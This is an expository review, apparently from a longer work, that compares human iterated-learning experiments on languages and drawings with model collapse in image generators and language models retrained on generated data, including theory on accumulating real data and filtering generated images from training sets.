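Random copying can produce this pattern, because near-duplicates accumulate long before the overall range of pictures narrows. If a model copies perfectly and each new set is a random sample of the old one, with repeats, only 63 per cent of the original pictures survive the first round and about 27 per cent survive five. With 1,024 pictures, though, the chance that two random picks differ falls by only half a per cent over those five rounds.

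This explanation fits the smallest chains well, since their pictures stayed sharp while duplicates appeared and parts of the original collection went missing. It cannot explain why the largest chain began to lose entropy while its models were still making new pictures. Shi and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but suggest limited data, errors in training and sampling, and the model's own bias. Sharpening can lower entropy, as Goyal and Yadav prove for an idealised case, but the main experiments did not use guidance, which can cause sharpening.

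Once clustering starts, it can reinforce itself. A network takes longer to start copying when it trains on more distinct pictures, and near-duplicates reduce that number. The same amount of training then leads to more copying, which produces more duplicates. In such a chain, the data increasingly outweigh any prior, and which pictures survive depends on which ones happened to be present earlier.

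### Do human chains distort or copy?

The distorted images have only a loose counterpart in human chains, such as the decorative patterns that Bartlett saw. But people tend to turn an unclear figure into something they recognise, which works against a slow build-up of meaningless marks. An image generator, by contrast, fits a faint texture whether or not it belongs to anything in the scene.

People copy when the material is easy enough, as Badham and colleagues' participants often did with black and white grids. Languages in iterated learning experiments also become easier to reproduce as they become more regular. Simpler material therefore passes down the chain more accurately in both people and networks.

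Someone who has learned a regular language is accurate because they know its rule, which also lets them name scenes they have never seen, whereas a network that is accurate because it has stored its training pictures has no such rule to apply to new cases. Experimenters could check for this difference in a text-to-image chain by holding back some captions in every round and testing whether later models can still draw them.

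## Communication and selection in human and machine chains

Most participants in the human chains so far only had to learn something and reproduce it. In ordinary life, people also use words and drawings to communicate, and they choose which ones to keep using. Communication and selection can both change what a chain preserves. In the simplest retraining chains, nobody has to recognise what a picture shows, and every picture goes into the next training set.

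### Languages that lose their words

*Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008) describes two versions of an alien-language experiment, each with four chains of ten people. The language had labels for 27 scenes. Each scene showed a square, circle or triangle that was black, blue or red and moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. At the start, every scene had its own random label of two to four syllables. Each participant studied 14 of the labelled scenes and then typed a label for all 27. The next person in the chain studied 14 of those answers, chosen at random.

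The researchers measured transmission error as the average share of a label that changed from one generation to the next, on a scale from 0 (identical labels) to 1 (completely different labels). They measured structure as the correlation between how much two scenes differed and how much their labels differed, and compared it with the correlations from 1,000 random reshufflings of the same labels.

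In the first version, transmission error fell by 0.75 on average. Some late participants typed all 27 labels exactly as the previous person had, after studying only about half of them. They could do this because few different words were left. The four chains each began with 27 different words and ended with 2, 4, 5 and 4.

The surviving words divided the scenes in an orderly way. In one chain, *tuge* came to mean anything that moved horizontally and *poi* anything that spiralled, while the words for bouncing objects varied by shape. Colour distinctions disappeared in all four chains, and one participant concluded that colour didn't matter to the aliens.

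This is a severe loss of variation within a set. The closest machine equivalent would be a generator that produces the same image for many different captions.

The second version added only a filter. If a word labelled several scenes in the training set, the experimenters kept one of those scenes, chosen at random. Participants had the same task as before and did not know about the filter. These chains ended with 16, 12, 12 and 23 words. Transmission error still fell, by 0.43, because people could now build labels out of parts. In one chain, nearly every label had one piece for colour, one for shape and one for movement, so a person who knew the pieces could label a new scene.

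The filter only prevented a word with many meanings from supplying many examples; it did not reward structure. It also gave learners fewer examples, since a language of ten words could provide at most ten instead of 14. Having fewer examples should by itself make it harder to keep many words, so this side effect is unlikely to explain why more words survived.

Four chains are a small sample, and the increase in structure in the second version is significant only on a one-sided test. However, *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* reports that a larger replication by Beckner and colleagues also produced structured languages.

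### A partner who has to understand

In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) replaced the artificial filter with real conversation. According to Kirby's later account, the scenes combined three shapes with four textures. Two people learned the same language and then took turns sending each other labels. The receiver had to pick the right scene from several. The next pair then learned the last labels that one of them had used. In a comparison condition, a single pair played throughout, so no newcomers had to learn the language.

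| Do newcomers learn the language? | Do people communicate with it? | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No (the first 2008 version) | A few words with many meanings |
| No | Yes | A separate, unrelated word for each scene |
| Yes | Yes | Words with one part for shape and one for texture |

This is the trade-off between compression and expressivity, and a compositional language does reasonably well on both counts.

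Participants already spoke compositional languages, so they might have imposed a familiar pattern. To check this, the researchers simulated learners with no such experience. Each simulated language assigned one of four two-letter words to each of four meanings, which combined two colours with two shapes, so there were 256 possible languages. Four of these use one word for everything. Another 24 give each meaning its own word, and eight of those 24 are compositional.

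The simulated learners' prior favoured simple languages, so languages with one word for everything had the highest probability. When speakers also avoided ambiguous words, compositional languages became dominant. The chains ended with one word for everything if speakers didn't avoid ambiguity, and with unrelated words if there were no new learners.

Speakers who avoid ambiguous words break the condition of faithful production, as sharpened production does. But here, avoiding ambiguous words preserved distinctions that the prior alone would have removed.

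### Drawings that work for one partner

Communication affects drawings differently. In *Foundations of representation* (2007), Simon Garrod and colleagues had people play a game like Pictionary, without speech, letters or numbers. One person drew items such as "art gallery", "Clint Eastwood" and "poverty", and another tried to identify them from a list. They repeated the same items over six rounds. In one condition, which Garrod describes in *Interaction and communication*, people drew for an imaginary audience and got no feedback.

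The drawings became simpler when a partner could respond, but repetition alone did not have this effect. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations* gives the example of a theatre. The first drawing had a stage, curtains, actors and an audience, and by the sixth game a line and two circles were enough. *Cognitive mechanisms for inferring the meaning of novel signals during symbolisation* explains that viewers understand the early drawings from what they see and the later ones from what they remember of previous games.

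Feedback therefore removed detail from each drawing, but partners could still tell a theatre from an art gallery. Feedback can also make groups differ more from each other. *Visual resemblance and interaction history jointly constrain pictorial meaning* found that different pairs' drawings of the same object became slightly less alike as the pairs kept playing.

*Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties* (Caldwell and Smith, 2012) reports an experiment with 17 groups in which one person used a black pen to convey colours such as pink and brown while three others guessed. After each round the drawer left, the most experienced guesser took over, and a new guesser joined. Even with newcomers joining, the signs became simpler over the rounds, and experienced members of one group could not understand another group's signs.

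Chains without feedback gave mixed results. Garrod, in *Can iterated learning explain the emergence of graphical symbols?*, found no systematic simplification when each person saw only the previous person's finished drawings. Kirby describes an experiment with Monica Tamariz in which abstract drawings did become simpler along a chain when people drew from memory, but stayed as complex as before when the original remained in view. Perhaps Garrod's participants could always rely on what they knew about theatres, whereas people copying an abstract drawing from memory had only their memory of it.

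### Language models with three filters

Guo and colleagues ran the most direct machine test of the role of communication, using text. They retrained two language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, for ten generations, each time starting from the same base model. One version of the chain passed on all 50,000 generated passages, another passed on a random 70 per cent, and a third passed on the 70 per cent that scored best on three reading tasks.

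A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it contradicted itself, and whether a summary kept its meaning. These checks took the place of the human partner who has to understand a label.

The measure of structure resembles the one from the 2008 experiment. It is the correlation between how similar two sentences are in meaning and how similar they are in grammatical form. "The nurse handed a cup to the boy" and "A clerk sent a letter to the judge" both describe someone transferring something to someone else, and both use the same construction. The score is high when such matches are systematic. For LLaMA-2 it changed as follows:

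| Passages kept | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Random 70 per cent | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Best 70 per cent | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Only the task-based filter preserved the structure. The random filter removed just as much text, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. In a separate test, the models had to translate sentences with new combinations of words into logical formulas. Accuracy started at 34 per cent, then fell to 21 per cent without a filter and rose to 41 per cent with the task-based one. Results with Mistral were similar.

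Even with the task-based filter, the number of different words fell by a fifth, compared with a half without a filter. Structure can increase while variety falls. In the first three generations of the unfiltered chain, the vocabulary shrank by 18 per cent while the structure score was still rising.

### What the rise and fall can prove

Guo and colleagues treat the rise and fall as the most distinctive evidence for iterated learning, since other accounts of model collapse predict only decline. In their explanation, repeated learning first makes the language more regular. Later, the language also loses useful distinctions because nobody needs to understand it.

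The human evidence for this pattern is incomplete. In the first 2008 version, the languages lost most of their words but ended much more structured than they began. It is reasonable to extrapolate that structure would fall later, since the measure of structure is undefined once a single word covers everything.

Compositionality can also rise and then fall without a prior. Suppose in every generation 30 per cent of arbitrary languages become compositional and 30 per cent of compositional ones permanently lose their distinctions. If all languages start out arbitrary, the share of compositional ones climbs to 44 per cent by the third generation and drops to 12 per cent by the tenth. Any process that removes irregularities before distinctions could produce such a curve.

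Guo and colleagues used their chains of artificially regular text to try to rule out the removal of irregularities as the cause of the rise in structure score. The score also rose at first in these chains, but only from 0.52 to 0.54 for LLaMA-2 and to 0.53 for Mistral. With natural text, the final scores of five identical LLaMA-2 runs differed by up to 0.04, so a rise of 0.02 is weak evidence against that explanation. Removing irregularities could still account for most of the larger rise with natural text.

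The fall in score depends heavily on temperature. Without a filter, the final score was 0.37 at a temperature of 1, 0.31 at the standard setting of 0.8, and 0.24 at 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the score ended only 0.04 below its starting value, although it peaked a generation later and may not have finished falling. Sharpened production seems to have caused much of the decline in the main experiment. With the task-based filter, the score ended at 0.39 even at a temperature of 0.5, so the filter offset part of this decline.

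The filter is the best result here, but it may not work by supplying communication. The scoring model never trained on the chain's output, so it applied the same outside standard in every generation. Flan-T5-XL, a scorer from another model family, led to almost the same final score (0.47), so the result is unlikely to come from a quirk of one scorer. But both scorers learned from human writing and may have given higher scores to passages that resembled it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter evaluates passages in one direction, without the back-and-forth of a conversation.

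### What an image experiment would need

These results are about text. For pictures to communicate, they must differ between captions, but pictures for the same caption need not differ from each other. The structured alien languages worked with one label per scene, but a generator that drew exactly one picture per caption would have lost most of its diversity.

An equivalent experiment would start with captions that combine a few features, such as three objects in three colours and three positions. Each generation would fine-tune the same base model, then produce more pictures than the next generation needs, at a guidance scale of 1. A second program, the matcher, would choose a caption for each picture from several similar ones. One chain would keep pictures that the matcher paired with the correct caption, another would keep the same number at random, and a third could keep the best-looking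 ones.

A fixed matcher such as CLIP would bring in outside knowledge in every round, as the text scorers did. A matcher trained only on the chain's own pictures would be closer to the 2015 experiment, in which both partners learned from the same lesson. Comparing the two would show how much of the benefit comes from communication rather than outside knowledge.

A simple calculation suggests that passing on only correctly matched pictures will move captions further apart and reduce the variation within each. In this calculation, each picture is a single number, and the pictures for two captions follow bell curves centred at −1 and 1, both with a variance of 1. A matcher that chooses the nearer caption is right 84 per cent of the time. Only its correct matches go forward, and the next model fits a new bell curve to each caption's numbers. After one generation, the gap between the captions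 grows from 2 to about 2.6, and the variance within each falls to 0.63. After five generations, the gap is about 2.9 and the variance is below 0.4.

The captions become easier to tell apart, and the pictures for each become more alike. The loss slows because the matcher makes fewer mistakes each generation and so rejects fewer pictures. Discarding the least typical tenth of pictures in every generation is much more damaging. Still, a filter that stops different captions from ending in the same picture could lower recall. Even without a filter, Hu and colleagues' pictures matched their captions better as they became less varied.

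### When people choose the pictures

People usually share only the generated images they like, and those images may later become training data. Ferbach and colleagues studied the theory of retraining on such curated images in 2024.

Suppose that a generator makes brown dogs 90 per cent of the time and white dogs 10 per cent of the time. People look at random pairs of pictures and keep one from each pair. The next generator reproduces the colours in exactly the proportions that people kept. With very large sets, so that drift is negligible, the percentage of white dogs depends on their preferences:

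| What people prefer | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown dogs | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White dogs | 10 | 19 | 34 | 57 | 81 | 97 |
| Whichever colour is rarer in the whole set | 10 | 19 | 34 | 57 | 32 | 54 |
| Half prefer brown, half prefer white | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When everyone prefers brown dogs, the white ones disappear almost at once. When everyone prefers white dogs, the set becomes more varied for three generations and then less varied, as white replaces brown. An experimenter who stopped after the third generation would conclude that human selection protects diversity. When preferences are evenly divided between the two colours, the choices cancel out. Only a preference for rarity keeps both colours common, because it always favours the less common colour. Once the rarer colour has first become the more common one, neither can fall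 below a quarter of the set.

Selecting pictures for something unrelated to colour could also affect the result. If people kept the sharpest pictures and the generator happened to draw brown dogs more sharply, white dogs would disappear even if nobody preferred brown. High guidance has a similar effect without any human choice, because it acts like selecting typical pictures.

### Likes and remixes in an art competition

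Actual preferences are less uniform. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) studies "remix parties" on Artbreeder, a website where people use image generators to combine pictures and text prompts. Each party starts with one picture. Participants can remix any picture entered so far and like one another's work. The data cover 130,882 pictures from 368 parties over 13 months.

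The researchers measured a picture's complexity by the number of segments a program found in it. Novelty meant being statistically unusual compared with pictures from other parties, so a novel picture could be original or merely incoherent. The researchers estimated how each feature related to the number of likes and remixes, allowing for several other influences.

More novel pictures received slightly more likes but slightly fewer remixes. The study estimated that a picture one standard deviation more novel than average got about 4 per cent more likes and 1 per cent fewer remixes. Complexity had a larger effect on remixing. A picture one standard deviation more complex than average got about 7 per cent fewer remixes, with no clear difference in likes. The statistical model explained only 9 per cent of the variation in how often people remixed a picture.

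Youngblood and colleagues suggest that people may choose simple pictures because they are easier to modify. If so, some of the simplification in human culture could come from what people choose to build on, as well as from how they remember or reproduce it. Ordinary laboratory chains cannot show this, because each participant must work with what the previous person produced. The instructions may also have influenced the results, since they told participants to keep some aspect of the original.

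The paper also reports that pictures became simpler, less novel and closer together during the parties, and that they converged on themes such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture. The evidence is weaker than these claims suggest. After allowing for the features of the source pictures, novelty and complexity fell by only about 0.01 standard deviations for each standard deviation of time. Complexity rose slightly with the number of steps from the first picture. The paper measured closeness as the distance between a picture and its sources, which does not show how varied all the pictures in a party were. The researchers identified the common themes by looking through a map of the pictures.

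The parties also do not test model collapse, because the generators did not train on the results. They are closer to Hintze and colleagues' loop of pictures and captions, with people deciding what goes in next. The study had no comparison group in which a program chose pictures at random, so it cannot show whether human choice made the parties more or less varied.

It does suggest that how a company measures popularity could affect a retraining chain. Training on the most-liked pictures would slightly favour unusual ones, while training on the most-remixed pictures would favour simple ones, even if the same people chose both sets.

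## Many teachers, unlike learners and fresh real data

Children learn their language from parents, neighbours and other children, who don't all speak alike, and they hear it used about things they can see. The convergence theorem, by contrast, assumes one teacher, one shared prior and no other source of information. Companies that train image generators are in a position more like the child's, because they collect pictures from many photographers and several generators, and new photographs keep arriving.

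### Several teachers for one learner

In *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, Smith (2009) changed only the number of teachers. In the simplest version, everyone in a very large population speaks one of two languages, A or B. Speakers of A say "a" 95 per cent of the time and "b" the rest of the time, and speakers of B do the reverse. Every newcomer is a sampling learner with a prior of 0.6 for A.

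If p is the share of people who speak A, the share in the next generation is:

one teacher: p′ = Σ_d P(A | d) [p P(d | A) + (1 − p) P(d | B)]

several teachers: p′ = Σ_d P(A | d) Πₓ [p P(x | A) + (1 − p) P(x | B)]

The product in the second formula runs over the utterances x in the data set d because a different person may have produced each one.

With one teacher, p settles at 0.6 wherever it starts. With three utterances from separately chosen speakers, A ends up with 98 per cent of the population if more than about 45 per cent of people speak it at first. If fewer do, B takes over and A ends up with about 3 per cent. The prior only moves the tipping point, which would be 50 per cent if learners had no preference.

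The majority wins because learners overreact to it. A learner who hears "a" twice and "b" once finds the data 19 times as probable under language A as under language B, and so chooses A with a probability of 0.97. This inference would be correct if one person had produced all three utterances and made one mistake, but here the "b" probably came from a speaker of language B. The learners are wrong about how their data were produced, which breaks another of the theorem's conditions.

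When both languages start with equal shares, A ends up with these shares:

| Prior of A | 1 utterance | 2 utterances | 3 utterances | 5 utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.997 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

More data makes the exaggeration worse, whereas maximising learners usually exaggerate most when data are scarce. Two teachers are enough to produce the effect. A stays at 0.6 when learners hear six utterances from one person, but rises to 0.99 when they hear three from each of two people. The effect depends on how reliably people speak. In the earlier example with *mostly-a* and *mostly-b*, where speakers used the other sound 20 per cent of the time, three teachers would raise the end point only from 0.7 to about 0.78, regardless of the start.

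Smith found the same pattern in the 256-language model that Dowman and colleagues had used. One language took over once learners heard roughly eight examples, twice the number of meanings. With fewer examples, many languages survived, in proportions somewhat more even than those in the prior.

All of these learners have to settle on a single language, even after hearing two. Smith suggests that learners who allowed for several kinds of speaker might restore the original theorem. Image generators aren't restricted in this way, because their hypotheses are distributions over pictures. Suppose 60 per cent of the dogs in a training set come from a generator that draws brown dogs and the rest from one that draws white dogs. A model that fits the set well will also draw brown dogs 60 per cent of the time. The share of brown dogs will grow only if something else favours common pictures, such as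 a low temperature or strong guidance. Having several teachers could then make a retraining chain depend on its starting mixture, but mainly because the sampling favours common pictures.

### Learners with different priors

In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) kept one teacher per learner but let the learners' priors differ. In their first simulation, learners estimate how often speakers follow a grammatical rule. Half expect 67 per cent, with a prior only as strong as evidence from three sentences. The other half expect 9 per cent, with a prior as strong as evidence from eleven. Over 20 generations, each passing on ten sentences, the chains settled at 27 per cent, below the average prior expectation of 38 per cent.

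The average outcome follows from how much each learner ignores the data. If a prior has the weight of s sentences and the learner sees n, the prior supplies a share w = s/(s + n) of the estimate. When a fraction πᵢ of the learners expects the rate μᵢ, the chain's long-run average is:

m = Σ πᵢwᵢμᵢ / Σ πᵢwᵢ

Here w is 0.23 for the first group and 0.52 for the second, which gives 27 per cent. The flexible learners also change more than the firm ones. In the mixed chain, the flexible learners follow the rule 36 per cent of the time instead of 67 per cent, while the firm learners go from 9 per cent to 17.5 per cent.

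A small minority of learners can strongly influence the whole chain. In another simulation, 95 per cent of learners had no preference and 5 per cent were almost certain that the rule always applied. The chain ended up following the rule almost 80 per cent of the time, although the learners' average expectation was only 52 per cent. The formula gives 78 per cent if each learner passes on a hundred sentences and 61 per cent if each passes on ten, because learners with no preference copy the minority's habits more closely when they see more sentences. With maximising learners, nearly everyone adopted the rule.

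When Navarro and colleagues gave every learner a slightly different prior, the mean shifted only if the most extreme learners were also the most confident and no equally confident learners opposed them. It can be hard to guess which expectations a mixture of learners will distort. In a simulated sorting task, mixing the learners greatly changed how evenly they divided items between two categories, but hardly changed their tendency to group similar items.

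The researchers then asked 320 people in Australia and the United States who would be prime minister after the 2016 Australian election. Each person first got advice from an imaginary friend who followed Australian politics but had been drinking. The friend recommended one of four names at random, including two retired politicians, one of them British. Americans followed the advice 60 per cent of the time. Australians tended to answer Malcolm Turnbull whatever the friend said.

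The researchers built the chains after the experiment by using one person's answer to select another person who had received that name as advice, so no participant learned from another. Once 10 to 20 per cent of the people in a chain were Australian, Turnbull was the most common answer. The influence of a confident minority made the Americans look better informed. In chains that were 90 per cent Australian, the Americans chose Turnbull 47 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent in an all-American chain.

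Chains made up only of Americans also failed to match the Americans' prior. A separate group of Americans, asked for probabilities without any advice, gave Gordon Brown 23 per cent, but the chains ended with Brown at 42 per cent. This could be because some people choose the most likely answer instead of sampling, or because the Americans differed from one another.

### A few dominant generators

The same formula describes a simple population of image generators that train on one another's pictures. Here πᵢ is each generator's share of the pictures, μᵢ is the average of some feature in its prior, and wᵢ is the weight of that prior relative to the data. If all the weights are equal, a generator that makes half of the pictures has half of the influence. Its influence exceeds its share only if its outputs respond less to new data than those of the other generators.

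The extreme case is a generator that stays in service without retraining, so that w is 1. If it supplies a tenth of the pictures and every other generator has a w of 0.1, it contributes 53 per cent of the long-run average. An old model could therefore keep influencing newer ones long after it stopped being the most popular.

A few services do produce huge numbers of pictures. *LatentStore* (2026) reports more than 2 billion images a month for Adobe Firefly by mid-2025 and 34 million a day for Midjourney, or about a billion a month. It is unknown how many of these reach anyone's training set. Because the weights are also unknown, and a real generator does not simply average its training pictures with its prior, the formula shows how dominance could arise but does not estimate how strong it is.

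### What people can see for themselves

Perfors and Navarro (2014), in *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world*, dropped the theorem's assumption that a language carries no expectations about what will happen. Someone who has seen only very small and very large squares may favour a language with words for "small" and "large" before hearing a single word of it. The chain then settles at approximately:

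π(h) ≈ Σₓ P(h | x) Q(x)

Q(x) is the probability that the world presents the events x, and P(h | x) is the probability of language h for someone who has seen those events but heard nothing said about them. If people see no events, P(h | x) reduces to the prior, and it depends more on the world as they see more events. The approximation requires each learner to see a representative sample of events.

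An earlier conference version, *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (2011), describes an experiment with 36 squares that varied in size and brightness. In one condition, both varied in even steps. A second condition had a wide gap between the small and large squares, and a third had a wide gap between the dark and light ones. The researchers ran two chains of 20 people in each condition. Every chain started with 36 random words, and each person learned half of the words before naming all the squares.

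As in other chains without a partner, most of the words disappeared. The remaining words mostly divided the squares at the gap. In chains with a size gap, the words matched the small-large division at 0.70 and the dark-light division at 0.08, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no better than chance. With a brightness gap the result reversed, and with even steps both scores were near zero.

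Two chains per condition is very few, though all four chains with a gap went the predicted way. The experiment also can't rule out that people have a different prior for each set of squares, in which case the chains would have converged to their priors, as the original theorem predicts. Either way, nobody could predict the surviving words from people's general habits without also knowing which squares those people saw.

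In a retraining chain, the captions correspond to the squares. They come from outside and can stay the same in every generation, while the pictures pass down the chain as the words did. Captions connect the chain to the world only weakly, because they specify what the next model has to draw but, unlike new photographs, contain no evidence of how it should look. Yoon and colleagues' Pokémon pictures degraded severely even though their captions never changed.

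### Replacing old pictures or keeping them

Most of the chains so far replace their data in every generation. Data can instead accumulate, with each generation adding its pictures to a pool that still contains the originals. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues made this difference central to the debate in 2024 with *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, and later researchers credit them with showing that accumulation can keep the error within a limit.

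The bell curve from earlier makes the reason easy to see. With replacement, every generation adds its full random shift to the mean, with a variance of about σ²/n. With accumulation, the second batch makes up half of the pool, the third a third and so on, and their shifts shrink accordingly. The variance of the total shift is at most:

(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.64 σ²/n

With 100 draws per generation, the curve keeps about 98 per cent of its expected variance however long the chain runs, whereas the replacing chain was down to 37 per cent after 100 generations.

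Accumulation also stops the prior from pulling the chain further with each generation. In the earlier example, with 1,000 pictures per generation and a prior with the weight of 150, a replacing chain moves halfway to the prior in five generations. The first model moves 150/1,150, or 13 per cent, of the way from the data to the prior. In an accumulating chain, the second model combines the same prior with the original pictures and new ones centred on the first model's estimate, so its own estimate is the same on average. This is also true of every later model, so the chain stays about 13 per cent of the way to the prior.

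Accumulation handles steady errors less well. If every model shifts its pictures by the same small amount in one direction, a replacing chain has moved 100 times that amount after 100 generations. An accumulating chain has moved only 4.2 times that amount, but its total shift keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of generations.

### When keeping everything is enough

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, worked out how far the result for bell curves extends. They consider any family of distributions and fit it by maximum likelihood. The process starts with n real samples. In each round, the latest model generates n more, and the next model trains on all the samples so far. No more real data are added, so after 99 rounds only 1 per cent of the samples are real.

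Collapse does not occur if the family is smooth, which roughly means that a small change in the model's parameters makes only a small change in the probabilities it assigns. The data must also be informative about every parameter, and each round must be large enough:

n ≥ c (log T + 1)² log²(7dT/δ)

T is the number of rounds, d the number of parameters, δ the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, and c a constant that depends on the family. Under these conditions, the error after T rounds is at most a constant times √(log(4d/δ)/n), which does not grow with T. For a model with a billion parameters and a 5 per cent risk, going from 10 rounds to 1,000 raises the minimum n only about eightfold. But c could be enormous for a real network, and nobody has calculated it for an image generator.

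Without smoothness, keeping the original data may not help at all. Barzilai and Shamir built a family of distributions in which the first model is almost perfect but the second can be badly wrong. The real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model gets this very nearly right, but gives a tiny probability to numbers between 2 and 3. There is about a one in five chance that at least one of the n numbers it generates lands there. The family also contains extremely narrow spikes, and a spike exactly on the stray number makes that number so probable that the best fit changes completely. A second construction uses a single family for all sample sizes, and its models collapse after a number of rounds that can grow as slowly as log log n.

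They call these examples artificial and think that neural networks mostly satisfy the smoothness condition, at least approximately. A more practical concern is that the guarantee covers only random sampling error in a model that fits its data as well as possible. It does not cover the errors that seem to cause most of the degradation in image chains, which occur when a network blurs fine detail or a guidance scale exaggerates it.

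### How much new real data is enough

Accumulation without new real data stops the error from growing but does not remove it. Roy Turgeman and Tom Tirer found the exact condition for removing it in the bell-curve case, in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, from November 2026. In each round t, a batch of nₜ new samples joins the pool. A share rₜ of the batch is real, the latest model generated the rest, and nobody can tell which is which. If Nₜ₊₁ is the size of the pool after the batch has joined, the fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if:

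Σₜ rₜ nₜ / Nₜ₊₁ = ∞

Each term is the share of the whole pool that consists of real data added in that round. The sum of these shares must grow without limit. With equal batches, nₜ/Nₜ₊₁ shrinks roughly like 1/t, so any fixed fraction of real data in each batch, even 1 per cent, meets this condition. A fraction that falls like 1/log t also meets it. If the fraction falls like 1/√t, the condition fails and the error levels off above zero.

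An estimate that converges in the long run can still converge too slowly to be useful. If more than half of each batch is real, the squared error of the mean falls about as fast as it would with real data alone. If less than half is real, the squared error falls like N^(−2r), where N is the size of the pool and r is the fraction of each batch that is real. Halving the squared error then takes a pool 32 times larger when a tenth of each batch is real, and about 10¹⁵ times larger when a hundredth is.

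Turgeman and Tirer also trained diffusion models on small photographs. They started with 5,000 real photographs and added 5,000 pictures in each of eight rounds, testing four different shares of real photographs among the added pictures. The added photographs were new in each round, as in Alemohammad and colleagues' fresh-data loop, but earlier pictures stayed in the pool. The first model had an FID of 33.8.

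| Real share of each batch | Final FID | FID from the same number of real pictures alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 75 per cent | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 25 per cent | Above 27 | 13.8 |
| None | 39.7 | 33.8 |

The order is as the theory predicts, and fresh photographs improved the model even when three quarters of each batch was generated. But in every run that included generated pictures, the model would have been better without them. With 25 per cent real photographs, FID fell to 27.0 by the third model and then stopped improving, although the theory predicts that the error should keep falling.

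A steady error in the generator would explain the stall. If each model shifts its pictures by a fixed amount, the pool ends up (1 − r)/r times that amount away from the truth, which is three times when r is a quarter. A simpler possible explanation is that, in only this series, the researchers trained each model from the fourth onward by continuing from the previous one at a lower learning rate. They trained the models in the other series from scratch. Each series ran only once. The models used no captions or guidance, and FID does not measure how much of the change was in variety.

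Yoon and colleagues' strongly guided chain deteriorated even when 90 per cent of the pictures in each training set were real, so something besides the share of real data must also affect the outcome.

### Generated images in actual training sets

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the share of generated images in a current image-training set. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data, so outsiders have little to measure.

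The nearest figures for images come from social media. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined top search results in Spain, Germany and Poland, and found AI-generated imagery in about 25 per cent of results on TikTok and about 5 per cent on Instagram. A difference that large suggests that the share of AI-generated images in a training set would depend heavily on where the developer collected the pictures.

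Measurements of the whole web cover text, so they can't be used as estimates of the share of images that are AI-generated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that nearly a quarter of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found strong signs of AI authorship on about 10 per cent of pages in July, but on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. The first estimate includes text that a person wrote and a model edited, which may explain part of the gap between it and Pew's 10 per cent.

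More is known about filtering. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise generated images and, before pretraining, removed those the classifier flagged with confidence. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes similar filters for several other generators. The developers of one, LongCat-Image, blamed even a small share of generated pictures for a greasy, plastic look that later fine-tuning could not fully correct. The developers of HunyuanImage 3.0 also dropped whole sources in which the share of generated pictures passed a threshold, because a classifier that checks one picture at a time misses too many.

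*LPM* (2026), which describes a system for restoring damaged video, gives a reason for removing generated pictures that is close to the theory of iterated learning. These pictures often have overly smooth surfaces and too little fine random detail, and the developers wanted to avoid biasing the model's learned prior toward synthetic textures. They were concerned more with how pictures look than with how varied they are.

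Filters miss some generated images, and perhaps more each year. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested three specialised detectors and three general AI models on 10,866 generated images from 2023 to 2025 that users had flagged in Community Notes, X's fact-checking system. The tools caught a steadily smaller share over the three years, while their false alarm rate stayed about the same. Images that mislead people may be harder to detect than ordinary ones, so the exact rates may not apply to a training set.

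If a quarter of the pictures a developer collects are generated, and the filter removes 80 per cent of these along with 5 per cent of the real ones, about 6.6 per cent of the remaining pictures are generated. That is twice the share that distorted the faces in Bohacek and Farid's experiment within five rounds. But their generated faces all came from the model they were training, so the same flaws returned every time. Pictures from many different generators would have different flaws, which might partly cancel out, unless the generators share a design or were trained on the same pictures. The generated pictures that a filter misses would also come disproportionately from the newest models, if detectors keep falling behind generators.

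A large developer's training therefore has little in common with a single-parent chain. The developer uses pictures from many generators and photographs taken before any of those generators existed. It also adds new photographs and removes much of what earlier models made. The chain better describes someone who repeatedly fine-tunes one generator only on its own pictures.
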